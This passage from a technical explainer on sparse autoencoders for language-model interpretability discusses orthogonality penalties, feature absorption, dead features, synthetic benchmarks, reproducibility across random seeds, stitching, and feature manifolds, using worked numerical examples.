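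OrtSAE may leave some absorption because absorbing features aren't always similar to the features they replace, and the penalty does little to separate features with low similarity. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the feature for starting with S. Its vector therefore needed only a small component for the first letter, and its similarity to that direction was 0.12. In two dimensions, a feature with the vector (1, 5) has a similarity of only 0.20 to (1, 0).

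### Penalising features that share a concept

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that a penalty should consider when features fire as well as where they point. For each feature i with nearest neighbour j, their loss is

$$\max(0,\cos(d_i,d_j))^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|+\|Z_j\|\big)$$

where Z_i lists feature i's activations over a whole batch. Suppose a concept appears in four inputs with strength 1. If one feature covers all four, its list has length √4 = 2. If two copies cover two inputs each, their lengths add up to 2√2 = 2.83. The loss therefore favours a single feature, even though the copies never fire together.

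Jin and colleagues retrained OrtSAE and the other designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the same width and number of tokens. C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE and a slightly lower nearest-neighbour similarity, without losing reconstruction quality. Matryoshka SAEs again had the least absorption but worse reconstruction. Jin and colleagues had an interest in C²R, their own method, doing best, but Korznikov and colleagues ranked the two older designs in the same order.

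They also point out that OrtSAE penalises rare and common features equally. A rare feature contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so the penalty could push it away from a correct direction before that direction has stabilised. C²R weakens the penalty for features with little activity, but Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may still suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

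### Should related concepts be orthogonal?

Nearly orthogonal dictionaries are possible. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound puts the minimum root-mean-square similarity between pairs of directions at about 0.02, and random directions almost reach this minimum. It is harder to tell whether the model's own concepts are nearly orthogonal.

The directions for unrelated concepts may be orthogonal. For related concepts, it depends on what the SAE should count as a feature. If "corgi" is a dog direction plus a difference vector, as in the H-SAE, the full directions for "corgi" and "greyhound" are similar because both include "dog". An orthogonality penalty would encourage the SAE to learn "dog" once and learn separate features for the differences, which seems desirable.

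But the difference vectors may also be similar to each other, because they all lie in a subspace with only a few dimensions. If 12 breeds were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions would be 30° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The penalty could separate them only by pushing them out of the circle's plane, away from the directions that the model uses. OrtSAE's penalty is weak enough that the reconstruction loss limits this. OrtSAE explains only slightly less variance, which suggests that the damage is limited on average, but rare concepts could be damaged more.

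Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, saw signs of this problem with a related method, which penalises a decoder vector if a small second SAE, trained at the same time, can easily reconstruct it from directions that other features share. On GPT-2 large, a moderate penalty made the correlations between different features' firing 7.5% weaker. It also raised the average interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, though only 51.6% of matched features scored higher. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, error rose by 13 to 20% and the correlations became stronger. Levinson suggests that this penalty forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data.

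Some merged features may also be worth keeping. An earlier SAE had a feature for Einstein that a second SAE could break down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person", but Levinson notes that Einstein may still deserve a feature. Someone looking for where a model represents Einstein would probably prefer one feature to three.

### Changing one concept at a time

Orthogonal features could be useful for interventions even if the original model's concepts overlap. Suppose a researcher adds a feature's decoder vector to the activations with a strength of 200. If another feature's direction has a similarity of 0.5 to it, the activation along that direction also changes by 100, compared with 20 if the similarity is 0.1.

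In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on maths problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder vectors. At each step, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE into the model and fine-tuned the model around it.

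One experiment used 12 features for male first names to swap one name for another in 30 maths problems, for 3,960 cases in total. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. First names are closely related concepts, so this is some evidence that separating related features can help.

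The benefit was less consistent on other measures. After a swap, the rest of the answer changed more with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty, and slightly less with the strongest. The task was also an easy one, because a person's name has no effect on the arithmetic.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the model to work with the penalised SAE, so their result shows that a model can adapt to nearly orthogonal features with little loss of accuracy on these problems. It doesn't show that the original Gemma represented the names that way, and an SAE for studying an unchanged model would need to capture that model's own representations.

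## Do live, distinct features match the concepts in the model?

On current evidence, live, distinct features only partly match the concepts in the model. In tests on synthetic data, SAEs with many dead features recover fewer of the true concepts, and keeping those features alive helps a lot. But an SAE with hardly any dead features can still miss concepts or blend them together. Nobody knows the true concepts in real models, so researchers compare SAEs with each other instead. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can share fewer than half their features.

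### A test with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from concepts that they define themselves:

1. Give each of 16,384 concepts its own direction in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation reduces their overlap.
2. For each activation, draw the concepts that are present. The most common appears in 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
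3. Apply a hierarchy. 10,880 of the concepts form 128 trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent, and only one child of each parent can appear at a time.
4. Give each concept that is present a random strength, and scale each child's strength with its parent's.
5. Multiply each direction by its strength and add everything up, along with a fixed offset.

An average activation contains 34 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features, a quarter of the total number of concepts, because real SAEs probably also have too few features.

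The main score for the dictionary is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs features with concepts one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. With n features, M concepts, and v_π(j) for the direction of the concept paired with feature j,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(n,M)}\sum_{j}\,|d_j\cdot v_{\pi(j)}|$$

A second score, uniqueness, is the number of different concepts that are the closest match for at least one feature, divided by the number of features. Suppose there are three concepts with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the SAE has two copies of (1, 0, 0) and one feature at (0, 0.8, 0.6). The duplicate lowers both scores. Uniqueness is 2/3 because both copies are closest to the first concept, and the MCC is (1 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6 because only one copy can pair with that concept.

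Neither score depends on when the features fire, so the benchmark also tests each feature as a detector of its concept. The F1 score is high only if the feature fires on most inputs that contain the concept and on few others. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

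Matching Pursuit SAEs, which subtract each chosen feature's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores.

### "Dead" features that still fire

Dead features became more common in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with AuxK. This was the lowest L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested and less than half the true average of 34. The features still fired occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

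These features activate occasionally, but they aren't useful because they don't detect anything in the data well. In real text, such a feature might represent a very rare concept, but that can't be the explanation here because even the rarest concept appears about 500 times in a million activations.

AuxK was part of the problem for Matryoshka SAEs because it trained every dead feature on the full dictionary's error, although features in the smallest nested dictionary have to help correct a much larger error. Giving each nested dictionary its own version of AuxK reduced the number of dead features but didn't eliminate them.

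### BeFOND and rare concepts

In October 2026, researchers used the same benchmark to test BeFOND, an SAE without an encoder. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, give each feature a probability of being on and update all the probabilities repeatedly for each input. In simplified form, the evidence for feature i is

$$a_i = d_i\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j\neq i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,r_j$$

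where r_j is the current probability of feature j. The last term subtracts whatever other features already explain. Suppose rain adds 2 to the wetness of a lawn and 3 to that of a roof, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. If we observe (2, 3), the evidence for the sprinkler is 4 − 2 = 2 when rain has a probability of zero, but 4 − 2 − 4 = −2 when rain is certain. An ordinary encoder with a fixed threshold can't make this correction in general, because it scores each feature from a single projection of the input.

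BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to remove the effect of how often each feature fires. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature's average update is proportional to that frequency. The most common concept in the benchmark is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, so its feature could learn 800 times as fast. Adam narrows this gap, but in a simplified analysis the ratio is still at least √800, or about 28. Vafaii and colleagues prove that with BeFOND the effect of frequency disappears completely only under idealised conditions.

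The table shows results for SAEs with 16,384 features, one for each concept. The F1 scores are for the rarest quarter of the concepts.

| SAE | Dead features | MCC | F1, rare concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
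| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 149 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Matching Pursuit | 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs resampled dead features every 2,500 steps. The modified BatchTopK SAE reserved a place in each batch for every feature's strongest activation. All three also used a different L0 and learning-rate schedule. Vafaii and colleagues trained each of the three only once, compared with three runs for the other rows.

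Half of the features in the original JumpReLU SAE were dead, and they probably caused most of its shortfall. If the dead features' directions were no better than random, with a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest concept, the live half must have averaged about 0.8, which is close to the modified SAE's score.

The number of dead features doesn't determine how well an SAE recovers concepts. The modified BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had about 500 dead features each, yet their F1 scores on rare concepts were 0.59 and 0.85. The ReLU SAE had fewer dead features than any of the modified SAEs and a much lower MCC. In a separate test with 4,096 features, ReLU SAEs had no dead features and an MCC of 0.60, while BatchTopK SAEs had about 45 dead features and an MCC of 0.73.

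The benchmark may have favoured BeFOND. BeFOND treats features as on or off, so varying strengths should be harder for it, and Vafaii and colleagues switched off the rule that scales a child feature's strength with its parent's. BeFOND's advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 features, BeFOND's best single feature classified labelled text with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

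### Same data, different seed

If SAEs found the model's true concepts, two training runs on the same data should give nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

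They paired the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

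Sharing increased with longer training and decreased with width and the number of active features. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, although ReLU SAEs did worse on the synthetic benchmark. Features that agree across seeds can still be wrong, because the training loss favours some errors, such as absorption, whatever the starting weights.

Many of the features that appear in only one SAE had good interpretability scores, although their average was lower. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. An SAE can therefore miss a concept that another run would have found, even if all its own features are alive.

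Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because the model and SAE width differ and they matched features using only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

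The features in the smaller group fired less than half as often on average and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. However, these features covered similar parts of the activation space from run to run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region along different axes.

Two sets of axes can span the same space even if no axis in one matches an axis in the other. For example, the vectors (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are at right angles to each other and span the same three-dimensional space as the ordinary axes. But none of them has a similarity above 0.67 to any ordinary axis, so no pair meets the 0.7 threshold for a match.

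### Stitching SAEs together

Comparing SAEs of different widths can show more directly what a dictionary lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method that they call stitching:

1. For each feature in the wider SAE, find the most similar decoder vector in the narrower one.
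2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the feature novel and add it to the narrower SAE. This usually lowers the reconstruction error, because the feature supplies something that was missing.
3. If the similarity is higher, adding the feature usually raises the error, because the SAE now represents the same thing twice. Instead, remove the similar features from the narrower SAE and put the wider SAE's versions in their place.

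Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Using a similarity threshold of 0.7, they found that 657 features in the wider SAE had no close match in the narrower one. One of these fired on "make sure", and the most similar features in the narrower SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When that feature was active, the narrower SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. The wider SAE's other 879 features mostly represented the same information as the narrower SAE's 768. The threshold isn't universal, and the paper used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

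Some features in the wider SAE each resembled several in the narrower one, which suggested that they were composites. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features, a test that Korznikov and colleagues later used to score composition. The second SAE had only 2,304 features but explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Copying individual vectors would have explained only about 5%, which means that many of the original features must share parts. Such composites are live, but they don't correspond to separate concepts.

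SAEs can keep or recover simpler features as their dictionaries get wider. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 had matches in all five wider SAEs, up to width 131,072. Some features for general concepts got worse at medium widths and recovered at larger ones. They argue that SAEs learn the most common concepts first and add rarer ones as they grow, if their sparsity is appropriate. If the same holds for the internal activations of language models, some apparent composites may result from intermediate widths.

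### Several features for one continuous concept

All these comparisons treat a concept as a single direction, but some concepts vary continuously. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a cycle in GPT-2's activations. Researchers call such a structure a feature manifold.

An SAE can tile a circle, covering it with features that each respond to one short arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle tiled it with 4, 8 and 24 features, and the loss fell slightly as the number of features grew. If 24 directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. At the usual threshold of 0.9, every feature would count as a near copy of its neighbours, yet each covers a different part of the circle.

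Features with close neighbours also seem to be more reproducible than isolated ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) had expected the opposite. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, they measured each feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. On Pythia-70M, in random pairs of one feature that reappeared in other runs and one that didn't, the reappearing feature had the higher average 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

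These neighbours were rarely near duplicates. A feature and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE had a correlation of almost zero, whereas a feature and its match in another SAE fired on mostly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. Copies that divided the inputs between them would also have a low correlation, but they would probably divide them differently in each run. The agreement between runs therefore suggests the neighbours represent real distinctions. An orthogonality penalty affects features with close neighbours most, so it could damage some of the most reproducible features.

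### When tiling crowds out rarer concepts

Tiling can still be a poor use of the dictionary. The 2025 analysis of manifolds treats an SAE as a budget of N features to divide among concepts. If concept i appears in a share p_i of inputs and gets n_i features, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i)\propto n_i^{-\beta}$$

A large α means that concept frequency falls quickly down the list. A small β means that the loss on each manifold falls slowly, so extra features keep reducing it slightly.

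Suppose a continuous concept appears in 10% of inputs, with β = 0.05. The nth feature for that concept lowers the loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × n^(−1.05). The first feature for a simple concept that appears once in a million inputs lowers the loss by 0.000001. Adding another feature for the common concept therefore lowers the loss more until that concept has about 3,300 features.

When α is smaller than β, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width, N. When β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With β = 0.05 and α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as wide finds five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single continuous concept, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features tiled the same manifold.

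It's unclear whether this happens in real SAEs. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is low enough to cause problems. But when the strength of the concept also varied, as it probably does in real models, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension, and the SAEs learned a set of axes instead of tiles. The paper describes this as the strongest argument that manifolds aren't a serious problem.

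The evidence on α is weaker. In two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the firing frequency of the feature at rank i fell roughly as i^(−0.74) and i^(−0.57). The paper infers an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by its own formula the exponents equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs on the safe side of the threshold. Firing frequencies are also only a rough guide to α, because absorption and tiling change how often features fire.

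In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, many features had very close neighbours, which could be tiles or duplicates. Similarity scores alone can't distinguish the two. Checking when the features fire would help, because tiles should respond to different parts of a continuous range.

### Finding missing concepts

Counting dead features or near copies can't identify a missing concept, because there is no feature to count or compare.

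Cosine similarity is more useful here for comparing features between dictionaries than within one. If a feature from a wider SAE, or from one trained with another seed, has no close match in the first SAE, it may represent something the first SAE missed. Adding the feature to the first SAE, known as stitching, shows whether it lowers the reconstruction error. The feature still needs checking, because it could also be a composite or reflect a different choice of axes.

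Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near duplicates and built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But selecting for reproducibility could discard rare concepts, because features that don't reappear across seeds tend to fire less often.

A concept that every SAE misses won't appear in any of these comparisons. If researchers can label examples of it, they can train a classifier on the activations to test whether the information is there, but they have to think of the concept first.
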